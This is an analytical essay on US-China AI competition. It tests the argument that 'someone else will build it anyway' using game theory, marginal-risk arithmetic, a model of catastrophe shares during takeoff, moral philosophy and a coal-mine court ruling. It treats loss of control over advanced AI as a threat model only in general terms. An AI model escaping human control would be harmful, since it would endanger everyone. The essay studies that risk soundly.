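# "Someone else will build it anyway": is it rational for a state to discount the risk of its own AI program?

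## The argument and the terms it uses

The United States and China are competing to build advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Some of the people who build such systems think one could escape human control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. A government that takes such figures seriously has to consider that its own program, or a company under its jurisdiction, could cause the disaster. A common answer is that holding back would achieve nothing, because a rival would build the same system anyway.

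In this debate, a catastrophe is a loss of control over AI or an AI accident that harms every country, including the one that caused it. Own-program risk is the probability that a state's own AI development, including its companies' work, causes a catastrophe. A state discounts that risk when it gives the risk less weight in a decision than the probability and harm warrant. This differs from time discounting, the economic term for valuing the future below the present. Restraint, the alternative to building at full speed, means slowing or pausing one's own capability development, alone or by agreement.

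From the point of view of one state, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. So global risk is about the same whether or not we build.
3. If someone builds it, being second is worse than being first.
4. Our program is no more dangerous than theirs.

Therefore our own accident risk should carry little weight in our decision.

The "so" in premise 2 assumes replaceability, the claim that if one actor holds back, another will do the same thing with the same result. Premise 1 supplies only half of that claim, that a rival will build. If the state holds back, the rival might build later, or more carefully because nobody is close behind, and either would change the result. The rival's program also doesn't make the state's own program harmless, since both can go wrong. To conclude that the danger is the same either way, a state has to believe that its marginal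 contribution to global risk is close to zero. That contribution is global risk if it builds minus global risk if it does not, with the rival's reaction included.

If a state believes that someone else will build the AI anyway, it can conclude only that building does little harm, which is not a reason to build. Premise 3, that second place is worse than first, provides the reason. In the extreme case, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Premise 4, on the comparative safety of the two programs, addresses the objection that if our engineers were more reckless than the rival's, overtaking the rival would raise the danger even if someone was certain to build.

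### The argument in use

On September 10, 2026, when reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." According to Business Standard, he was concerned that failing to "win AI" would put the United States in "a very bad position". Three days later, in Ireland, reporters asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept more regulation. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen", according to Business Day's *Trump criticises ‘very negative forces’ raising AI concerns* (2026). Trump asserted premise 3 in its barest form but not premise 2, since he denied that there was a danger rather than arguing that American restraint would leave it unchanged.

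In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But he thinks American companies can slow down only within the lead they hold. If they slowed further, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he regards as a significant national security risk, as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

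On this version of the argument, the American lead gives the country time for caution, but less than it needs. Trump put the lead at about a year. David Sacks, his former AI czar, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Neither figure reaches the top of Amodei's range of one to two years, and a country that used its whole lead for safety work would end up level with its rival. Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead. Kumari lists his proposals, including tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he believes could widen it over the next three to five years. He also wants to attempt a common rule, a limit that binds all the racing parties at once, though he doubts that it can go very far. In a television interview that Business Day covered, he said that checks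 for cheating would have to be "ironclad" and that he did not know whether this was possible.

The Chinese government responded two days after the essay appeared. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the quoted remarks, Guo neither claims that China would build regardless of American choices nor offers to slow down. The newspaper objected to containment, understandably, since Amodei had proposed both a joint slowdown and a wider American lead in the same text. Chinese officials also have their own version of Premise 3, in which the American lead is the thing to fear. The commerce ministry accused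 Washington of pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry, and a senior security official wrote that "certain nations" were using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

The American debate had shifted a little by the end of the year. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay, of November 30, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, but also held that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treated premise 1, that China would continue at about the same rate if the United States slowed, as a "common intuition". It disputed that the US would lose its lead by slowing down.

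### Three positions that sound alike

"We cannot slow down because of China" can express quite different beliefs about the danger itself.

One position is that the risk is negligible. Trump took it again on September 14, when he called the fear "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) says that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, also considers AI risks overblown. People who hold this view do not need competition with China to justify the risk, because they see almost no risk to justify. For them, the rivalry is a reason to avoid the burdens of regulation.

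Someone else may think the risk is real but outweighed by the danger of losing. Amodei's limit on unilateral slowing reflects this view, because he believes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier taken a similar position, calling for an American "sprint to superintelligence" ahead of China. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) traces that call to a 2024 report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the view to its extreme when he said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes his remark alongside Trump's. If Bessent's claim were literally true, accident risk would be irrelevant to the decision, however large it was and whoever caused it.

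The remaining possibility is to think that the risk is real but that one's own share of it is small. Liu Shengyu, a Chinese engineer at the AI company DeepSeek, put this unusually clearly. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he wrote in September that if he slacked off or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models "would develop all the same". Liu was writing about losing his own craft to AI, not about catastrophe, and he spoke for himself and not for a state. But the reasoning has the same form: my holding back changes nothing, so I may as well go on.

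Only this small-share position is the argument set out in the four premises. Its motive is also the fear of losing, so people easily confuse it with the view that losing would be worse than an accident. A state that holds that view counts the full risk of its own program and judges defeat to be worse, whereas a state that relies on its small share excludes most of that risk before making any comparison.

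Two imagined cases show how the positions differ. If the rival disappeared, a government that thought the risk negligible would keep building at full speed, while the others would have reason to slow down. If the rival were instead a close ally whose victory would do us no harm, a government that raced because it feared losing would no longer have a reason to race. A government that believed its share was small would also lose its motive for racing, but it would still think that slowing down made nobody safer. Different evidence would also weaken each position. A serious accident would count against the belief that the risk is negligible, but not against the small-share argument, since the danger is already one of its premises. Evidence that rivals slow down when the leader does would weaken that argument.

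### Lower weight and lower estimate

A state can discount a risk by lowering its estimate of the probability or by giving the danger less weight in its decision. If *p* is the estimated probability that the state's own program causes a catastrophe, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the state gives this danger when it decides whether to build, then the danger enters the decision as *w* × *p* × *H*. Halving *w* therefore leads to the same policy as halving *p*, and an outsider who sees only the policy cannot tell which the state has done.

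Premises 1 and 2 could justify a lower weight but not a lower *p*, because they are about what would happen without us. If they are true, most of the danger would exist anyway and should not count against our choice. But the fact that China is training a powerful model is no evidence that an American laboratory can control its own. An official who goes from "they will build it anyway" to "our program is safe enough" has moved from a claim about weight to a claim about probability without supporting the second claim. Premise 4 makes this mistake tempting because it mentions safety, but it only compares the programs, and two equally dangerous programs can both be very dangerous.

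The lower weight also applies only to the decision whether to build. How carefully to build is a separate decision, and the presence of a rival does not show that care would be wasted. A state that uses the same low weight for both decisions is making an additional assumption.

Neither kind of discount is a mistake by definition. A bias is a systematic error in estimating or weighing, so a single bad guess does not show one. A rational response is the best choice given accurate beliefs and the state's own goals. A low weight is therefore correct if the state's marginal contribution is tiny, and a low estimate is correct if the evidence points to a small *p*. Calling a response rational in this sense is not praise, since a government that cares only about its own citizens may respond rationally by exposing everyone else to danger. A government that chooses sensibly on the basis of a falsely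 low estimate does not meet the definition, because its beliefs are inaccurate. Taken alone, Trump's flat "no" is equally consistent with a bias and a considered judgment.

### Two games

A state's best choice depends on what its rival does, and game theory has two simple models of this. In the tables below, each side either restrains its AI program or races. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with our rank first and the rival's second.

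In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Defecting here means racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives us a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The rival faces the same comparison, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had shown restraint.

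In a trust game, also called an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only if it fears the other will defect.

| Trust game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We race | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each side now ranks joint restraint above racing alone, so the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to restrain itself. If we treat the ranks as amounts and call that probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is better when *q* is above one half. This threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and it rises as the outcome for a state that restrains alone gets worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*q* for restraint and 2 + 2*q* for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever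 the value of *q*.

Which table fits AI depends on whether a state prefers winning alone to a pause by both. Winning alone is more attractive if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, but less attractive the more likely the winner's own system is to cause a catastrophe, which would harm the winner too.

Descriptions of the AI race often don't settle which table applies. Continuations, an investor's blog, describes AI laboratories as unable to slow down alone without losing position, though all would be better off if they slowed together. Both tables fit that description, which leaves open whether a laboratory would still want to race if it were certain the others would hold back. If it would, every party has a standing motive to cheat and an agreement needs enforcement; otherwise, credible reassurance could be enough. Amodei's remark that the incentives to pull ahead are very large suggests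 the prisoner's dilemma. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that also allows for a "Trust" case, in which both sides prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat.

Whether premise 1 holds also depends on the choice of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the rival's best move whatever we do, so "rivals will build whatever we do" follows from the payoffs. In the trust game, the rival's move depends on what it expects from us, so the premise is false as stated, even while the rival is racing as hard as it can. A government cannot work out which game it is in by watching the rival race, because in both games two sides that expect each other to race will race.

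## How to count one state's contribution to a global risk

According to premise 2, global risk is about the same whether or not we build. To check that, we need a rule for combining the risks of two programs. There are two simple rules, and for some pairs of programs they give opposite answers.

Let *a* be the probability that our program causes a catastrophe if we run it to completion, and let *b* be the same probability for the rival's program. Assume for the moment that the rival carries on in the same way whatever we do.

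### When both programs can fail

Suppose the two programs run in parallel and either can cause the catastrophe. The world avoids it only if both programs turn out safe. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability of that is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so global risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If we stop, only the rival's program is left and global risk is *b*. Our marginal contribution is the difference, *a*(1 − *b*). The factor 1 − *b* appears because our program adds risk only in cases where the rival's would have turned out safe.

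When *a* and *b* are both 0.10, global risk is 0.19 if we build and 0.10 if we stop. Stopping removes 0.09, or nine tenths of our own risk, even though the rival still builds. Our contribution shrinks to a tenth of our own risk only when the rival's chance of causing a disaster, *b*, reaches 0.90. More rivals also reduce our contribution, but even with five, each with a risk of 0.10, the chance that all of them turn out safe is 0.59, so 59 percent of our risk is still additional.

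The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two programs fail independently. If both sides train similar systems by similar methods, one hidden flaw could ruin both. In the extreme case, either both programs cause a catastrophe or neither does. With *a* = *b* = 0.10, global risk is then 0.10 whether or not we build. If the rival's program fails in half of the cases in which ours does, global risk is 0.15 and stopping our program removes 0.05. An official could therefore defend premise 2 by arguing that the two programs share their flaws, but would need evidence about engineering, which the fact that China is building does not provide.

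### When only the winner's program matters

Now suppose that whoever finishes first ends the contest, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The probability that it does is *a* if the system is ours and *b* if it is the rival's. If we compete and win with probability *w*, global risk is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. If we stop, the rival wins and global risk is *b*. Our marginal contribution is therefore *w*(*a* − *b*).

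When the two programs are equally dangerous, the contribution is zero for any value of *w*, and premise 2 is exactly true. When ours is safer, the contribution is negative. Our running example will use *w* = 0.6, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20. If we race, global risk is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. If we stop, it is 0.20. A state with these beliefs would increase global risk by stopping, even though its own program has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

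| Picture | *a* | *b* | Risk if we build | Risk if we stop | Our contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| Parallel | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | +0.01 |
| Parallel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Single winner, *w* = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Single winner, *w* = 0.6 (running example) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Single winner, *w* = 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

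With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.20, building adds 0.08 to global risk in the parallel picture and subtracts 0.06 in the single-winner picture. The two rows differ only in whether the loser's program still counts.

People who say that someone else will build it anyway are assuming the single-winner picture, usually without mentioning it. The singular "it" implies that there will be only one system, and so one source of risk, and that the only open question is who will build it. If both programs run, there are two sources of risk. Premise 4 depends on the same assumption. In the single-winner picture, whether building helps or harms depends on how our program's safety compares with the rival's. In the parallel picture, our contribution is above zero whenever *a* is above zero and *b* is below one, so even a state with by far the safer program adds to the danger by running it.

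### Which picture fits AI

The single-winner picture is most plausible if first place brings a decisive strategic advantage, because a state with that much power could shut down its rival's program if it were willing to. The argument needs premise 3 in its strong form, because if second place means only lost markets and influence, the loser keeps training its own models, and the risk from its program adds to the risk from the winner's.

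So far, countries have developed AI in parallel. American officials estimate that they lead China by six months to a year, and both countries keep building. The single-winner picture is a forecast that the leader will eventually use a gap of about that length to end the contest. Even if the forecast is right, either program could cause a catastrophe before then.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled both possibilities in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The model follows a leading country and a follower six months behind it through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader needs 18 months to complete this period at full speed. Each month carries some chance of catastrophe, partly from using a model of a given capability and partly from training a stronger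 one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both risks. Gan applies two rules for when the danger ends. Under one rule, the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, for example by a defensive intervention. Under the other, each program stays dangerous until it has finished its own takeoff.

When both countries race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent under the first rule and 99 percent under the second. Gan says the first rule is an assumption, not a result of the model. This rule is slightly less extreme than the single-winner formula, because the follower can still cause a catastrophe before the leader finishes.

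A government that doesn't know which picture is right can weight each by its probability. Let *s* be the probability it gives to the single-winner picture. With the risks of the running example, its expected contribution to global risk is −0.06*s* + 0.08(1 − *s*), or 0.08 − 0.14*s*. This is zero when *s* is four sevenths, about 0.57. If *s* is lower, building adds to global risk even though the rival's program is twice as dangerous. So this government could claim that its program makes the world safer only if it were more than about 57% confident that the first finisher will end the contest.

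### What "anyway" has to cover

Premise 1 does not specify when the rival would build, and the date matters because safety research continues in the meantime. If the rival would reach the same capability three years later than we would have, it would have three more years of knowledge about controlling such systems, some of it perhaps from our own research. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, but a delay has some value whenever researchers learn anything about safety during it.

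The risk also depends on how careful the rival is, which we can't infer from the fact that it is building. *b* might be higher or lower than *a*, and it might change if we stopped competing.

A catastrophe, as defined here, harms every country whoever causes it, so who builds the system affects the risk of an accident only if some builders are safer than others. "Better us than them" is usually a claim about power. It may be a very good reason to race, but it belongs to premise 3 and doesn't support premise 2.

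Whether the rival will build is a matter of probability. If it is 80 percent likely to carry on when a state stops, it only partly replaces that state's program, and restraint could still leave a 20 percent chance that neither builds.

### Dividing a catastrophe between two countries

Gan also calculates how much of the global risk originates in each country. For each program and each month, Gan works out the probability that neither program has caused a catastrophe so far and that this one then does. Adding these probabilities across the months gives a figure for each country, and the two figures sum to the global probability.

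In one scenario, all the leader's companies limit capability research to 2.5 percent of their computing power, instead of the 50 percent they would use at full speed. Global risk is then 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader and 33 from the follower. In the full-speed race, 67 points came from the leader and 13 from the follower. Slowing down makes the leader's own program much less dangerous, but it also gives the follower's program more time to go wrong before anyone finishes.

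This second effect can outweigh the first. Gan tests a cap on monthly risk, where the leader slows just enough to stay under the cap and moves the spare computing power into safety research. Another rule makes the leader's researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. Without a follower, the cap would cut the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the older-model rule would cut it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, global risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the cap and to 87 percent under the older-model rule. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous, so the follower catches up and two highly dangerous programs run at the same time.

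| What the leader does | Global risk (%) | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if each program stays dangerous until it finishes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Caps monthly risk | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |
| Makes researchers use older models | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Holds capability research to 2.5% of computing power | 57 | 24 | 33 | 83 |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety, without slowing | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
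| Uses 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Pauses for 12 months and keeps up safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |

(Because of rounding, the two countries' figures do not always add up to the total.)

The last column shows global risk without the finishing line, when the leader's arrival doesn't make the follower's program safe. Neither of the two backfiring rules raises the risk in that case. The ceiling leaves it at 99 percent, and the older-model rule lowers it slightly. So in this model, the claim that caution can make the world more dangerous depends on the same assumption as premise 2. Even with that assumption, most of the precautions in the table lower global risk, several of them by a lot.

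Gan stresses that none of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and keeps to a fixed path whatever the leader does. The paper therefore does not show that China accounts for 33 points of a 57 percent risk.

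The leader's 24 points do not measure how much global risk would fall if the leader stopped. Gan warns that the figures are not marginal effects, and the full-speed race shows why. Without a follower, the leader's catastrophe probability is 75 percent. With one, global risk is 80 percent. The follower therefore adds 5 points, but the division by country assigns it 13, because in many of the cases where the follower fails first, the leader would have failed later. The gap can be much wider. If two parallel programs each have a risk of 0.90 and are equally likely to fail first, global risk is 0.99 and each country's share is 0.495, but either country would remove only 0.09 by stopping alone.

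The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes the same point with an example about saving lives. Two people together save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone. If either had stayed at home, two people would have died, so each should count two lives, not one, when deciding whether to act. Contributions counted this way don't have to add up to the total. Here they add up to four, though only two lives were saved. In a race between two equally dangerous programs with a single winner, each state's contribution is zero, although the catastrophe could not happen if both stopped.

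### The philosophers' version

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act does not matter. He found this argument very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences.

Glover separated the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the argument that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes one baked bean from every villager's plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover's answer is that each bandit has done his fraction of the harm. This rules out smallness as an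 excuse but not replacement, because it does not cover the case where another bandit is waiting to take his place. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer who thought that slacking off would change nothing, could plead both excuses, but the United States and China can plead only replacement because neither country's program is small.

The best-known case of replacement comes from Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the work more zealously. If only results count, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores George's special responsibility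 for his own actions and asks him to discard the commitments on which he has built his life. Glover discussed the objection under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle", as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) notes. The name refers to the Russian novelist's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him.

George reasons, as in the running example, that someone will do the work and that it is better for the safer party to do it. But the laboratory has only one post, so George keeps the other chemist out by taking it. A state that starts an AI program doesn't keep its rival out unless it wins and then shuts the rival down. George would also work slowly and without enthusiasm, which is the whole benefit of hiring him, whereas a state that enters a race tries to go as fast as it can.

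Williams's own objection, which appeals to integrity, doesn't apply very well to states either. Integrity belongs to a person with a life to lead, but a government acts on behalf of other people, who would have reason to complain if it left them in greater danger to avoid doing wrong itself. If the single-winner picture were true and a state's own program really were the safer one, integrity would be a weak reason for the state to stop.

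In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) took on the harder case, in which no one person's restraint would prevent the harm. Two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each man can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that neither man's act, taken singly, harms the victim, but that both men act wrongly because together they harm him. He defined the guilty group as the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. It has to be the smallest because a larger group, made up of the two gunmen and someone uninvolved, would also meet the rest of the definition.

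Two AI programs that were both certain to end in catastrophe would fit this case exactly. With *a* = *b* = 1, the parallel formula gives each state a contribution of zero. Each state would be right that stopping alone would save nobody, even though the two programs together would cause the catastrophe.

An agent who kills someone can also pass Parfit's test. In another of his cases, X has given someone a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do this and that X is the real murderer. A state that builds AI to prevent a rival from causing a disaster may see itself as Y. But Y knows that the man will die within minutes anyway, whereas no government knows that its rival's program will end in disaster.

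Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In the draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to what people together do. A person should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of the goodness of its possible effects, each weighted by its probability given what others are likely to do. He also remarked that it would be hard to be sure that either of two shots would have killed. If there is a 5 percent chance that the other gunman will miss, holding fire has a 5 percent chance of saving a life, which is reason enough not to shoot.

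Applied to AI, the later view again judges a state by its marginal contribution to the risk. If the programs run in parallel, this counts against building whenever the rival's program might turn out safe. The two views disagree about a race that only one program can win, when the programs are equally dangerous. On the later view, accident risk is then no objection to building, but on the earlier view the two states together still act wrongly. *Overdetermination and Obligation* offers an alternative to the earlier view, on which right and wrong in such cases depend on the intentions of those who act, not on the consequences of what the group does. A government that builds to keep a more reckless program from winning would then be judged differently from one that wants the prize and uses the rival as an excuse, though outsiders would find it hard to tell which was which.

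Parfit's remarks on small chances also apply to a state whose contribution really is tiny. He thought someone might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer could not reasonably ignore the same chance of killing a million. With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.90, our program adds only 0.01 to global risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, about eight billion people, the added risk would amount to 80 million expected deaths.

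### A coal mine that others might have replaced

Courts have ruled on the same argument. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused permission for an open-cut mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, most of it for making steel. The company applied premises 2 and 4 to coal. It argued that the greenhouse gases would reach the atmosphere whether or not he approved the mine. Its expert said that if Australian mines didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and that emissions might then rise because Australian mines work to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

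Preston rejected both claims, chiefly because the company had not proved them. India was taxing coal and tightening its pollution rules, so it was not certain that a new mine would open there. Developing countries might also follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The company had given no evidence about supply or price, which would affect how far other coal could replace the lost output. Preston cited a 2017 American appeal ruling against a federal agency that had assumed other suppliers would replace all the lost coal if it refused to lease land for mining. The judges found nothing in the record to support this "perfect substitution assumption" and thought it contrary to basic economics. When coal becomes scarcer, its price tends to rise and some buyers use less of it.

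AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), a legal commentary, credits the expert evidence for allowing the judge, Preston, to dismiss this "market substitution" defence. But the experts also agreed that other existing and approved Australian mines could supply the same kind of coal. That addresses the concern about dirtier mines abroad, but it also suggests that steelmakers would have burned much the same quantity of coal from somewhere else. This is in tension with Preston's conclusion that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions. The ruling did not depend on this point, because he held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to justify refusal.

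Preston also said that the substitution argument is logically flawed, since an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical and uncertain alternative might cause the same one. His objection about uncertainty is sound, but the claim of a logical flaw is doubtful, because if the replacement were certain and identical, refusing the mine would leave the atmosphere exactly as it was. The foreign coal mines were hypothetical, whereas the Chinese and American AI programs already exist, so this part of the judgment helps critics of either program less than it helped the mine's opponents.

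The judge put the burden of proof on the company, and that part of the reasoning does carry over. The company wanted credit for the replacement, so it had to show that there would be one. A government that wants to discount most of the risk from its own program is asking for the same kind of credit, so it would have to show how soon the rival would reach the same capability and how carefully.

Like Glover, Preston dealt with smallness separately. He thought it irrelevant that the mine's emissions would be a small fraction of the world total, because the total consists of such fractions. One ruling he quoted was the Hague Court of Appeal's 2018 decision in a case against the Netherlands. The state had argued that its emissions were minimal and that it could not solve the problem alone. The court replied that this did not release it from taking the measures within its power. The Netherlands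 had also denied a causal link, and the court objected that if it accepted this, every state could excuse itself by pointing to the inaction of the others. That objection gives a court a reason to refuse the excuse to all states, because if every state could use it, the harm would go ahead with nobody answerable for it, but it doesn't show that any one state's excuse is false.

### What replaceability excuses

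Suppose all the conditions hold, meaning that the first to finish ends the contest and a state's rival would finish just as soon and no more safely. Premise 2 is then true, and the state may leave its own accident risk out of the decision whether to build, because stopping would make nobody safer.

The excuse covers little beyond that decision. It would not clear the state of responsibility if its own system caused the catastrophe, just as the second bullet does not clear the first gunman. It also holds only while the rival keeps building. If the rival offers to stop provided the state stops too, "they will build it anyway" is no longer true, and the state needs another reason to refuse.

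Even if someone else would build the AI anyway, a state has no excuse for being careless with its own program. In the single-winner picture, each percentage point that a state takes off its own program's risk takes *w* points off global risk, which is 0.6 of a point in the running example. This holds even when the two programs are equally dangerous and the decision to build makes no difference to global risk. In the parallel picture, the reduction is 1 − *b*, or 0.8 of a point.

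A safety measure may slow a state's program and so lower its chance of winning the race. In the running example, a measure that cut *a* from 0.10 to 0.09 without slowing us down would reduce global risk from 0.14 to 0.134. If it did slow us down, global risk would still fall as long as our chance of winning, initially 0.6, stayed above about 0.545. So a state that believes its own program is twice as safe as its rival's, and cares only about global accident risk, should be willing to give up about five percentage points of its chance of winning to make its program one percentage point safer.

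## The case that racing despite the risk is rational

Governments want to avoid accidents, but they also want to win, or at least not to lose. Several models show that this can make moving fast a government's best choice, even when every government judges the risks correctly and cares about avoiding catastrophe.

### A race in which care costs speed

The formal work starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI, the only one that can do harm, works as intended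 with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.9 × 0.595, or about 0.54. The careful team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut its own precautions, and then the first team has a reason to cut again.

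Teams stop cutting precautions when the extra danger outweighs the better odds of winning. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The same cut makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = μ/(*en*) and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(*en*). (If μ is at least *en*, all teams choose complete safety.) In the two-team example, *s* and the probability of disaster are both 0.5. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions, but neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

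With five teams instead of two, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely in this example. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67 percent, higher than when they know nothing. The stronger team then knows how large its lead is and takes only as much care as the lead allows, which is very little when the rival is close behind. Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only within the lead they hold follows the same logic.

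*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this model to study companies that promise to give away part of an enormous profit. If the losers value the causes that receive the money, losing is less bad for them, which in effect lowers enmity. In the example with known capabilities, halving the effective enmity would cut the risk from 67 to about 42 percent. So a large part of the danger comes from how much worse losing is than winning.

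### Why second place might be intolerable

An enmity close to 1 is a strong assumption for two countries that trade with each other, but policy writers who want the United States to race have given reasons to assume something like it. In his Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Marc Thiessen argues that falling behind in AI is far more dangerous than falling behind in the nuclear arms race was. He draws on Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country with too few missiles during the Cold War could build more, whereas a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. Brose wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible without slowing down. In the Oxford model those two aims conflict, because every precaution slows development.

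*AI Race*, an earlier case for competing by Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch, dates from the time of GPT-4, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. They describe a race with no finish line, like the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either side could catch up later, but even a short period of weakness was dangerous. They fear that if China caught up in AI but did not expect to stay level, Xi Jinping might decide to move against Taiwan while he could. They also argue that economic strength has decided large wars and that AI will increase that strength.

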